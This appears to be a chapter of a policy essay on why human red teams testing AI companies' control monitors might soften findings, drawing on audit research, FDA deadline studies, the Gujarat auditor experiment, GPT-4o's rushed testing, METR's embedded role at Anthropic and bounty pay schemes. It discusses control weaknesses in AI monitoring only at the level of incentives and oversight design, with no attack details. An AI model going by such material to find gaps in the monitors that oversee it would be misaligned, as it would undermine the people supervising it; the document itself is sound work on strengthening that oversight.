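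Some ways of softening findings are also more likely to be discovered than others. If a manager keeps every draft, lowering a grade from "high" to "medium" may be quite risky. Abandoning a promising line of attack might carry only a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery, which makes the expected loss just 1,000 dollars. If a company checked its testers' wording more closely, they might therefore report their findings more candidly but search less thoroughly.

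People don't weigh such gambles strictly by the formula. Moore and colleagues point to psychological research in which people facing a certain loss tend to prefer a gamble, even one that could leave them worse off. That would favour softening, which replaces a sure cost with a small chance of a large one. But research in the same tradition has found that people often give too much weight to small chances of disaster, which helps to explain why they buy insurance. At a 2 per cent chance of discovery, this second tendency would discourage softening.

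### Bias that nobody intends

The model describes a tester who deliberately chooses whether to soften findings. Moore and colleagues think that professionals with a conflict of interest probably make such calculations only in exceptional cases, and that unconscious bias is far more common. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to look for evidence that supports it, and to examine opposing evidence more critically when they can't ignore it. They can do both while sincerely trying to be fair, and in the research Moore and colleagues review, professionals were as vulnerable to this bias as anyone else.

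A red teamer could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an attack gets past a monitor in four trials out of ten. A tester who dreads a delay might wonder whether the four successes were a fluke of the set-up and rerun the trials, but might never question the set-up if every attack had failed. Each decision would look like ordinary scientific caution, and the tester would honestly deny having softened anything.

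Moore and colleagues call the gradual version of this "moral seduction" and give an imaginary audit as an example. In the first year, the auditor lets the client keep an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. In the second year, the client slightly breaks the rules, and the auditor overlooks it, partly to justify the earlier decision. In the third year, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping that the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year, the auditor and client are hiding their past practices together. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The first steps could also happen to a red team that tests one model after another. If it rated a gap in the monitoring "medium" last time, rating the same gap "high" now would mean admitting a mistake.

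A red team's findings may also depend on who receives them. People who must justify themselves to a powerful audience with known views tend to shift towards those views, often without noticing. A red team that reports to the manager of a launch knows that the manager would prefer findings that don't delay it.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested the idea experimentally and found that people's judgements shifted easily when they had a connection with an interested party. The shift persisted in private judgements that gave people a clear incentive to be objective, so they apparently believed their own biased assessments. This makes penalties a less promising solution. In the model, a higher chance of discovery deters softening, but it would not deter testers who don't know they are softening their findings.

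A red team should be somewhat less likely than an auditor to drift toward the company's view, because it devises its own attacks and writes its own report, while an auditor mostly approves or rejects accounts that the client has written. Moore and colleagues cite a study in which people were more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. An evaluator who reviews a company's own risk report is closer to the auditor's position.

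Researchers still dispute how much the bias damages real audits. Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality, and studies of whether consulting fees bias auditors conflict. Nelson, a critic of their proposals, wanted to trust the profession and gather more data before reforming it. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) answered in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was riskier than reform. Reform may have been the right policy, but the data were still missing. A later field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, tested the bias more directly.

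### Drug approvals just before a deadline

There is data from drug regulation on what happens when delays are easy to see and bad decisions are not. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to finish its reviews by fixed deadlines. The FDA had six months to review "priority" drugs and twelve months for others, reduced to ten in 1997. It was supposed to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten, and missing that target put tens of millions of dollars of its staff funding at risk.

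*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) argues that missing a deadline and making a poor decision carry very different penalties. Anyone can see a missed deadline, and the punishment is certain and quick. The harm from a poor decision is uncertain, hard to measure and slow to appear, if it appears at all. A tester who must choose between delaying a launch and risking a missed flaw faces much the same imbalance.

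One analysis covered the timing of 1,034 FDA drug approvals between 1950 and 2008. After the six-month deadline for priority drugs was introduced, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines, the rate in the sixth month had been unusually low.

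Among 337 approved drugs, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious label warning, and 6.92 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons. The estimates adjust for the disease each drug treated, how many similar drugs existed, its priority status, the company's experience and the year. Both are very imprecise. Their standard errors give 95 per cent ranges of roughly 1.2 to 9 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals.

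The dispute over the data began when the FDA found mistakes in an earlier version of the work, which Carpenter and two colleagues had published in March 2008. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five black-box warnings but said that the agency had "missed a whole bunch" in its own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15 per cent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe safety problems, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent. The corrected percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed cases could noticeably change the gap between them.

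Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli then objected in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study contained several clear errors and left out obvious confounding variables (other differences between the drugs that might explain the result). With corrected data and additional variables, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. At least one of these critics had worked for the FDA, the agency under criticism: Nardinelli had answered the 2008 study as an economist there. That doesn't make their choice of variables wrong, but it is a reason to check it carefully.

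The evidence that drug approvals bunch before the deadline is more convincing than the evidence for an effect on safety. That effect is plausible but unsettled, partly because drugs that take the whole review period may have been difficult cases from the start.

Even if the effect is real, softening explains only part of it. FDA staff told government inspectors that they lacked time to debate applications and rushed to finalise labels at the end of a review. Someone who runs out of time may miss a danger without any wish to overlook it. The FDA's reviewers also belonged to the body that made the decision, whereas a red team only advises. The drug studies support the claim that people try to meet a visible deadline at some risk to quality. They provide much less evidence on whether a reviewer who had already found a serious danger would play it down.

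### The week of testing before GPT-4o

A similar deadline shaped OpenAI's testing of GPT-4o, which launched in May 2024. The testing was the company's first big chance to apply its new procedure for assessing catastrophic risks. In a Washington Post article published that July and reprinted by the Sun Journal, three anonymous sources said that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a date chosen by OpenAI's leaders. One source said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers fitted the work into a single week despite complaints from employees.

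A member of the testing team, also speaking anonymously, accepted that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week had been enough to complete the tests. The team had rehearsed and arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also warned OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to study the results. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and promised more time in future.

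Nobody in the account alleged that a tester found a serious danger and played it down, and employees had expected the model to pass. The episode is evidence that a launch date can limit testers' search for dangers. Whether it did so here depends on what a longer search would have found, which the account does not indicate.

It also describes a fallback plan that weakens the argument for softening. In April the team had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A serious finding would therefore have changed which version went out, perhaps without delaying the launch. In the model, the plan made *D* smaller and probably *k* as well, since colleagues would have had less to resent.

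The story describes OpenAI in 2024, and the company has since revised its procedures more than once. Judging by what testers told Axios two years later, the shortage of time has persisted.

### Reasons to expect full reports

Many people who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour chose the work because they worry about such behaviour, so *v* may be large for them. The tester in the invented example needed a gain of just over 31,000 dollars to report in full, and plenty of people would give up that much to avoid hiding a danger they believed in. Some have given up more, including Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on the risks of far more advanced AI. He resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

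This is a strong reply to the idea that testers knowingly bury serious flaws for money, but it is weaker against unconscious bias, which doesn't require bad motives. Concern about safety can also give evaluators a reason to soften their findings. They may think that a blunt report on today's fairly safe model would lose them the access needed to test next year's more dangerous one. Few people would question METR's concern about safety, yet its own account of its 2026 pilot shows that its need for good relationships with companies influenced some of its choices. The evaluator's reasoning could be correct in a particular case, but it applies equally well next year, when access will again seem worth protecting.

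Concern for reputation should also encourage testers to report control weaknesses, because a tester who misses an obvious one looks incompetent when someone else finds it. Audit firms similarly face lawsuits and disgrace if they approve false accounts, but Moore and colleagues doubt that such distant and uncertain threats can outweigh an immediate wish to please a client. They add that even if a firm wants to protect its name, an individual auditor's career may depend on keeping one client happy. Arthur Andersen had a valuable reputation to lose, yet US regulators found that it had conspired to hide accurate accounting data at Waste Management, which overstated its earnings by 1.43 billion dollars over five years. This single case doesn't show how many other audits were honest because the auditors feared for their reputations.

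Concern for reputation should discourage softening more in red teams than in auditors, because auditors normally issue clean opinions, while red teams are expected to find flaws. A red team that keeps finding nothing begins to look unnecessary. Some outside evaluators may even have an incentive to exaggerate, since alarming results attract more attention. But a team can report a dozen minor flaws and still understate the one that would stop a launch, so the number of findings is a poor guide to whether a team is softening its report.

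Finally, delay can itself cause harm. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that strict drug review may deprive patients of helpful treatments and discourage companies from developing new ones. Average FDA review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, and some patients surely benefited. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. Delaying an AI model that helps doctors or programmers also delays those benefits.

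These are reasons for the decision-maker to accept a risk, but they can weigh them properly only after reading the full finding. A tester who thinks a flaw isn't worth a delay can write "high severity, but I would launch anyway". This is harder if company rules require a postponement for every "high" rating. A tester who considers such a rule too strict can get round it by writing "medium", and may feel that doing so is responsible.

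## Independence from the company being tested

The delay cost affects a tester through people and arrangements, such as a boss who wants the launch, a fee, or a login that the company can cancel. Independence means removing those connections. In the model of the tester's choice, it lowers *s*, the tester's share of the delay cost, and *k*, the personal cost of having caused the delay. It doesn't help the tester find anything, and a tester who has too little contact with the system may find less.

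### Five kinds of independence

A tester can depend on a company for several things at once, and independence in one respect doesn't bring the others with it.

A tester has an independent reporting line when nobody with a stake in the launch can give the tester orders or decide on their promotion. A company can arrange this without hiring outsiders, for instance by having its red team answer to a board committee instead of the head of product. An independent reporting line seems to matter even within a single firm. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Griffin and Tang on one credit-rating agency. The agency's internal surveillance team judged bundles of loans more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Both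 teams worked for the same agency, so a difference in employer can't explain the gap.

A tester is financially independent of a company if it could stay in business without the company's payments. METR, which runs on donations, mostly meets this standard. It still depends on companies for access, because it can't test a private model that a company declines to share. A company could therefore end METR's work on its models after a bad report.

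Independence of selection means that someone other than the company picks the tester. If the company picks the tester, a reputation for leniency would help the tester win future jobs, even if a neutral fund pays the tester's salary.

The last kind is independence from social ties to the company, such as friendships, connections to former colleagues and the hope of a job there. A government inspector who used to work at the company could lack only this kind.

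The FAA's airport red team took no money from airlines, and no airline could choose or dismiss its members. But the team reported to FAA managers, whom Bogdan Dzakovic accused of protecting the airlines.

### Ratings that issuers pay for

Companies that sell bonds often pay the agency that rates them, so credit ratings can help show whether payment affects a rater's judgment. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

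The gap widened with the amount of business at stake, as you would expect from a conflict of interest. If the agencies had only used different methods, the gap should have been about the same for every client. The comparison isn't conclusive, because companies that bring an agency a lot of business may also be harder to rate. Still, a testing firm with one or two very large AI clients would be in a similar position to the agencies with the most business at stake, where the gap was widest.

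### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The safeguards were strict on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate.

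Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. Plants under the ordinary system that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were evidently skipping many of the measurements.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 of them under the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

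- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central pool of money raised for the study.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random fifth of the readings. These visits came without warning, typically about ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges never audited plants of this class, so they weren't competing for the work.
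- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system. They gave the auditors no warning, and the results had no effect on anyone's pay. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the plants were actually releasing.

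For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were above it. They put 73 per cent of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

Like a reading just below the limit, a "medium" grade for a serious control weakness avoids trouble for the client without looking suspiciously good.

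The new system reduced false passes by about 80 per cent and the average under-reporting of pollution levels by nearly 70 per cent. Some auditors still reported dishonestly. For airborne particles, auditors placed 39 per cent of plants in the band just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the repeat readings.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, so the researchers could check whether better firms had simply joined the trial. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new terms. A direct comparison of those firms' readings with the repeat measurements gave a result in the same direction but was too imprecise to rule out chance. Much of the lenient reporting therefore seems to have come from the terms of the job rather than the auditors' character.

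This is strong evidence about deliberate misreporting but weaker evidence about the unconscious bias that worried Moore and colleagues, because an auditor who invents a reading without taking a sample knows the reading is made up.

#### Effects on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the effect, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

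The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose, probably because of how the regulator responded to violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was only slightly over. Plants cleaned up where an honest report was likely to have consequences for them. Similarly, an honest red-team report might change little if the decision-maker routinely accepts the risk.

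#### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay mattered. But everyone in the new system moved to accuracy pay at once, so something else that changed at that time could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that the repeat checks helped, because auditors under the old system became more accurate after one of their plants had received a surprise visit.

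Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could take a higher fee and keep inventing readings, or hand some of the money back to the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

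They tentatively estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300. They also warn that the results might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

### What could carry over to control red teams

The central pool is the easiest part to copy. AI developers could pay into a fund, and a body with no stake in the launch could pay the testers from it. The fee would have to cover a thorough search, because neutral funding wouldn't make up for too little paid time.

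Random assignment is harder because only a handful of teams can search an AI company's internal monitoring for control weaknesses. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms, each doing a fairly standard job that took about three days per plant per year. Choosing at random among four teams would still be useful, because a tester would not lose the next job by writing a harsh report.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a contract brings a testing firm $400,000 in profit, and that when the company being tested chooses the tester, a harsh report cuts the firm's chance of getting the next contract from 80 to 30 per cent. The harsh report then costs the firm $200,000 on average. If the tester is instead drawn by lottery from four firms, each has a 25 per cent chance whatever it wrote last time, so a harsh report costs nothing. But if the company can veto one name, the harsh firm's chance falls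 from 25 per cent to zero, which costs it $100,000 on average, half as much as when the company chooses. With so few testers, a right to object would need to be limited to real conflicts of interest or security problems, and someone other than the company would have to judge each objection.

Assignments would also need to last longer. Duflo and colleagues suggest periods of more than a year when an auditor needs time to learn the client's affairs. A control red team may need weeks to understand how a company's monitors work together. But people who work side by side for two years tend to become friends, so a reform that makes selection independent could create social ties between the red team and the company.

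Repeat checks transfer least well to AI red teaming. Anyone with the right equipment can measure the same chimney ten days later and expect a similar number. A second red team might miss a control weakness that the first one found, or find one that the first missed through bad luck. The company might also have changed the monitor between the two tests. The checkers in Gujarat had no stake in the contracts they were checking, whereas a second AI red team would probably either compete with the first or include many of its former colleagues.

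The trial also had a regulator that could order plants to accept the assigned auditor. Without such an order, the company most worried about its monitoring would be most likely to stay out.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that these evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk directly to staff. But it also says that there are no standards yet for what the evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

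METR's team started in October. Six METR employees have company equipment and workspace at Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Hugging Face has its own interest here because it was in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

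Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, several foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

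AI companies give METR a significant number of free tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. METR uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens for testing a company's model are part of access to it, but those for METR's other research are closer to a gift, since METR would have to raise money to replace them.

Operational independence is harder for an embedded team to maintain. Six people who rely on Anthropic's equipment and internal tools can't do this job without Anthropic's cooperation. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relationships affected its 2026 pilot, which suggests that this kind of dependence matters in practice, even for an evaluator that takes no fees.

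Accenture has a different weakness because it also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, which gives it commercial reasons to stay on good terms with a leading model supplier like Anthropic. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work, including red teaming and testing safeguards. A firm as large as Accenture could survive losing Anthropic's goodwill, but the research on audit partners suggests that a manager who wrote a harsh report might fare worse.

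### Governments and rivals as testers

A government tester answers to ministers and is funded by taxes, so it does not directly lose money when a launch is delayed. But it may still need the company's permission to test a model before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models that the government expected after an AI safety summit the previous November. Cooperation has improved since then, and both OpenAI and Anthropic now work with the institute, but this cooperation is largely voluntary.

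In 2026, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions in METR's report on how far AI was accelerating the company's research. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not share the full report or the missing information because the material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee took no money from Anthropic, but it had to rely on an evaluator that Anthropic had chosen.

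Rival developers have also tested each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their results that August. A rival has plenty of expertise and no reason to protect the other company's sales, and it might even exaggerate the problems it finds. But when two companies test each other at the same time, each can expect a harsh report to provoke one in return. The 2025 exercise is also a poor guide to how rivals would behave when their findings could delay a launch, because the models were already on sale. A control red team also needs to study a company's internal monitors, and few companies would let a competitor do that.

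These arrangements leave different parts of the problem unsolved:

| Tester | Reporting line | Money | Continued access | Selection | Social ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own red team | Depends on who manages it | Dependent | Dependent | Company chooses | Close |
| METR at Anthropic | Independent | Mostly independent | Dependent | Company chooses | Some, which METR discloses |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Independent | Shared business interests | Dependent | Company chooses | Unknown |
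| British government institute | Independent | Independent | Largely voluntary | Government sets it up | Unknown |
| Rival developer | Independent | Competing interest | By mutual agreement | By mutual agreement | Unknown |
| Auditor in the Gujarat trial | Independent | Independent | Protected by the regulator | Random | Not measured |

### Conflict rules and audit mandates

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes the fullest set of rules. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with the companies they audit. Standard terms of engagement would stop a company from shopping around for a favourable auditor. People moving between AI companies and auditing, in either direction, would have to wait out a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

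Disclosure is the easiest of these rules to adopt and probably the weakest. A reader who learns that a tester earns half its income from one developer knows to be wary, but can't tell which findings to correct or by how much. Standard terms should be more effective, especially if they also stopped a company from ending an engagement early because it disliked the results.

Cooling-off periods can exclude needed experts in a small field, because many people who know how an AI company's monitoring works learned it at an AI company. A two-year wait might keep out a tester whose old friends still run the monitors, but it might also keep out the only applicant who understands them. To address the shortage of expertise, the paper proposes letting auditors subcontract or form consortia. A consortium could use a former employee as an adviser and have someone else grade the findings.

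*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This body would be based on the one that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since a 2002 law. Three of the paper's 48 authors work at METR and others work at organisations that assess AI models, so some of them might gain from a larger market for audits, though several of the proposed rules would restrict those organisations.

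Governments have begun to require or encourage audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes an Illinois law signed in July as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits start in 2028. Companies that signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later.

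Under a legal mandate, a company that dismisses one auditor must hire another, but the mandate doesn't by itself protect an auditor who writes a harsh report. A developer that can choose its auditor has an obvious reason to choose a lenient one. Under Gujarat's old system, a court required audits and auditors could serve the same client only for a limited time, yet 29 per cent of audit readings were still false passes.

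The shortage of testers makes this worse. Six large companies are looking for auditors at once, and the field already faces political suspicion. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted and funded work on the dangers of AI. A company could use the controversy as a pretext for passing over a strict evaluator.

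### Whether METR can check Anthropic

Amodei's September essay compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. SE Gyges (2026) rejected the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answered the title's question with an unqualified no. Bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

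Gyges regards social ties as the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors, and suggests that it pay an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. Gyges also objects to METR's size. It has about 35 employees, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and Gyges thinks only a few of them work directly on evaluating models.

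The financial argument is partly that free tokens are worth money, possibly millions of dollars, even if METR would never resell them. The other part is that METR has indirect financial ties to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded a programme at the research organisation RAND, which gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

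The funding link through RAND is the weakest part of the case. Even if the suspicion is right, a donor two steps away could do little to punish METR for one harsh report, and it isn't clear that a funder of AI safety work would want to. The staffing objection is strong against the claim that METR supervises Anthropic as a whole, but it matters less for a red-team exercise on one set of monitors, where a single tester has found real weaknesses in three weeks.

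Gyges treats Anthropic's power to end the arrangement as the least important objection. It may be the most important one for a control red team, because METR has admitted that this kind of dependence influenced it. There is no comparable evidence about friendships, but that doesn't rule out their influence, since people seldom notice it in themselves.

The main reply to Gyges is that outsiders can't find the most serious flaws without inside knowledge. People with access only to the public product can't see a control weakness in an internal monitor, however independent they are. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely reveals the conditions of a company's own tests or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. The people who understand these systems well enough to attack them also form a small community, so some friendships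 between testers and company staff are almost unavoidable.

Legal powers wouldn't supply the missing expertise either. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before the science can support it. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but AI controls have no equivalent rules, so even a government auditor with full powers would have to rely on judgement, probably that of people much like METR's staff. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, also reported doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence.

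This reply justifies deep access and some tolerance of social ties, but not letting Anthropic choose the evaluator and end the work whenever it likes. The same six people could do the same tests if an outside body had appointed them for a fixed term.

There is little evidence so far of how METR would fare in a dispute with Anthropic. Its November report reached a serious conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic broadly agreed, as White told the committee, so the finding wasn't a hard test of METR's independence. METR would face a harder test if, in the week before a launch, it reported a control weakness that would delay the release and Anthropic disputed the finding. Anthropic could make METR more likely to stay independent in such a dispute by giving up, in advance, its right to remove METR during a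 fixed term, except for a breach of security or confidentiality. If Anthropic intends to keep METR anyway, it would lose very little by making this promise.

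## Paying for findings and penalising misses

A tester who doesn't depend on the company loses little by reporting a control weakness, but also gains little by looking for one. A flat fee from a neutral fund is the same whether the tester spends the last week on a difficult idea or repeats attacks that have already failed. A reward for findings can make the difficult idea worth pursuing. In the model of the tester's choice, this reward raises *v*, the gain from a full report, and a penalty for missed flaws raises *L*, the loss if someone later traces the softening.

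A company or fund could pay its testers a fixed wage unrelated to the release, a bounty for each accepted finding, a reward that rises with severity, or a wage with a penalty for flaws that other people find later. Suppose a tester has 30 working days, enough to find either 30 trivial flaws or one severe control weakness. With invented rates, the four schemes compare like this:

| Scheme | Pay for 30 trivial flaws | Pay for one severe flaw | Easiest way to game it |
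|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a day, whatever happens | $30,000 | $30,000 | Stop looking and keep the wage |
| $5,000 per finding | $150,000 | $5,000 | Collect trivial flaws, or report one flaw as several |
| $1,000 for a trivial flaw, $150,000 for a severe one | $30,000 | $150,000 | Argue for higher grades |
| $1,000 a day, minus $100,000 if someone else later finds a severe flaw | $28,000 on average | $30,000 | Warn about everything, so that nothing counts as missed |

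In the last row, the missed flaw has an assumed 2 per cent chance of being discovered. At these rates, the flat bounty rewards the tester for doing the wrong work, and the penalty has little effect. Pay weighted by severity looks best, but it requires an honest grader.

### The case for a fixed wage

Fixed pay can be the right choice, although it looks like the weakest of the four because it rewards only turning up. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, where they sought to explain the many employers who pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well. Their illustration was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so critics feared that teachers would neglect whatever the tests left out. One teacher in South Carolina went further in 1989 and gave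 pupils answers to a state test to earn a better performance rating.

The formal argument assumes a worker who has limited attention and will do a certain amount of work without extra pay. If neither of two tasks carries a bonus, the worker is willing to divide that attention however the employer wants. Once the employer pays a bonus for the task that is easy to measure, every hour on the other task costs the worker money, so the worker abandons it. If the job is worthless without that other task, the employer does better paying no bonus.

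A red team's accepted findings are easy to count. It is much harder to measure whether a tester followed up an odd result, worked out how two monitors could fail together, or explained a flaw clearly to the engineers who had to repair it. A bonus per finding would draw testers away from this work, which is probably necessary for finding some severe control weaknesses.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus for the measured task is larger when doing one task makes the other easier. A tester who collects small flaws in a monitor may learn how it works and find a serious flaw sooner, in which case a bounty for small flaws would do less damage.

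Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong bonuses, and the rest to another, with weak bonuses or none. A company could pay outsiders bounties for flaws that anyone can reproduce, and pay a smaller team a fixed wage to investigate the monitoring system as a whole.

The tester's pay must be independent of the release in practice, so promotions can't depend on successful launches either. Even then, a tester on a fixed wage earns the same whether or not they report a flaw, so not wanting to upset colleagues could be enough to keep them quiet.

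### Bounties and the price of a hard search

At a flat rate of 5,000 dollars per finding, a trivial flaw that takes one day to find pays 5,000 dollars a day, while a severe flaw that takes 30 days pays about 167 dollars a day. The severe flaw would have to pay 150,000 dollars to match the trivial one's daily rate, assuming the search succeeds. If only one such search in three finds anything, the reward has to be 450,000 dollars, and a tester who can't afford two failures in a row may want more.

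Trivial flaws eventually run out, and a programme can refuse to pay twice for the same one. But a red team usually has only a few weeks, which may not be long enough to find all the trivial ones.

There is good evidence that larger rewards for serious flaws bring in more reports of them. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in one of its bounty programmes for software security from $31,337 to $101,010, and left the rewards for the least sensitive products unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), whose authors all had Google affiliations, compares the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Outsiders reported about 10 bugs of high or critical severity a month before the change and about 15 a month after it. The average payment for such a bug rose from roughly $2,300 to $7,600. If the higher rewards caused the whole increase,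 Google paid about $17,000 for each additional severe bug, because it also had to pay more for the ones it would have received anyway.

Reports that reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. The number of newcomers stayed about the same, but a few were unusually productive, and experienced participants shifted towards the most valuable targets. Wang and colleagues found no similar increase in two other Google programmes whose rewards had not changed, but they warn that something outside the programme could still have contributed. The evidence is strongest for bugs in the most sensitive products, where the reward had risen most.

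Even Google's new maximum would fall short of the 150,000 dollars in the example. A bigger difference from control red teaming is that nobody in Google's programme had a reason to hide a bug. The participants were outsiders, the products were already on sale, and reports didn't delay anything. The study is therefore good evidence that money changes where people search, but it provides little evidence on whether it would persuade a tester to report a flaw that might delay a launch.

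### Who should grade severity

Weighting pay by severity moves the conflict from searching for weaknesses to grading them. If a "medium" earns $20,000 and a "high" earns $150,000, the tester gains $130,000 by getting a finding graded "high" instead of "medium". The company may have far more at stake, because a "high" could lead to a delay that costs hundreds of millions. Neither the tester nor the company should decide the final grade.

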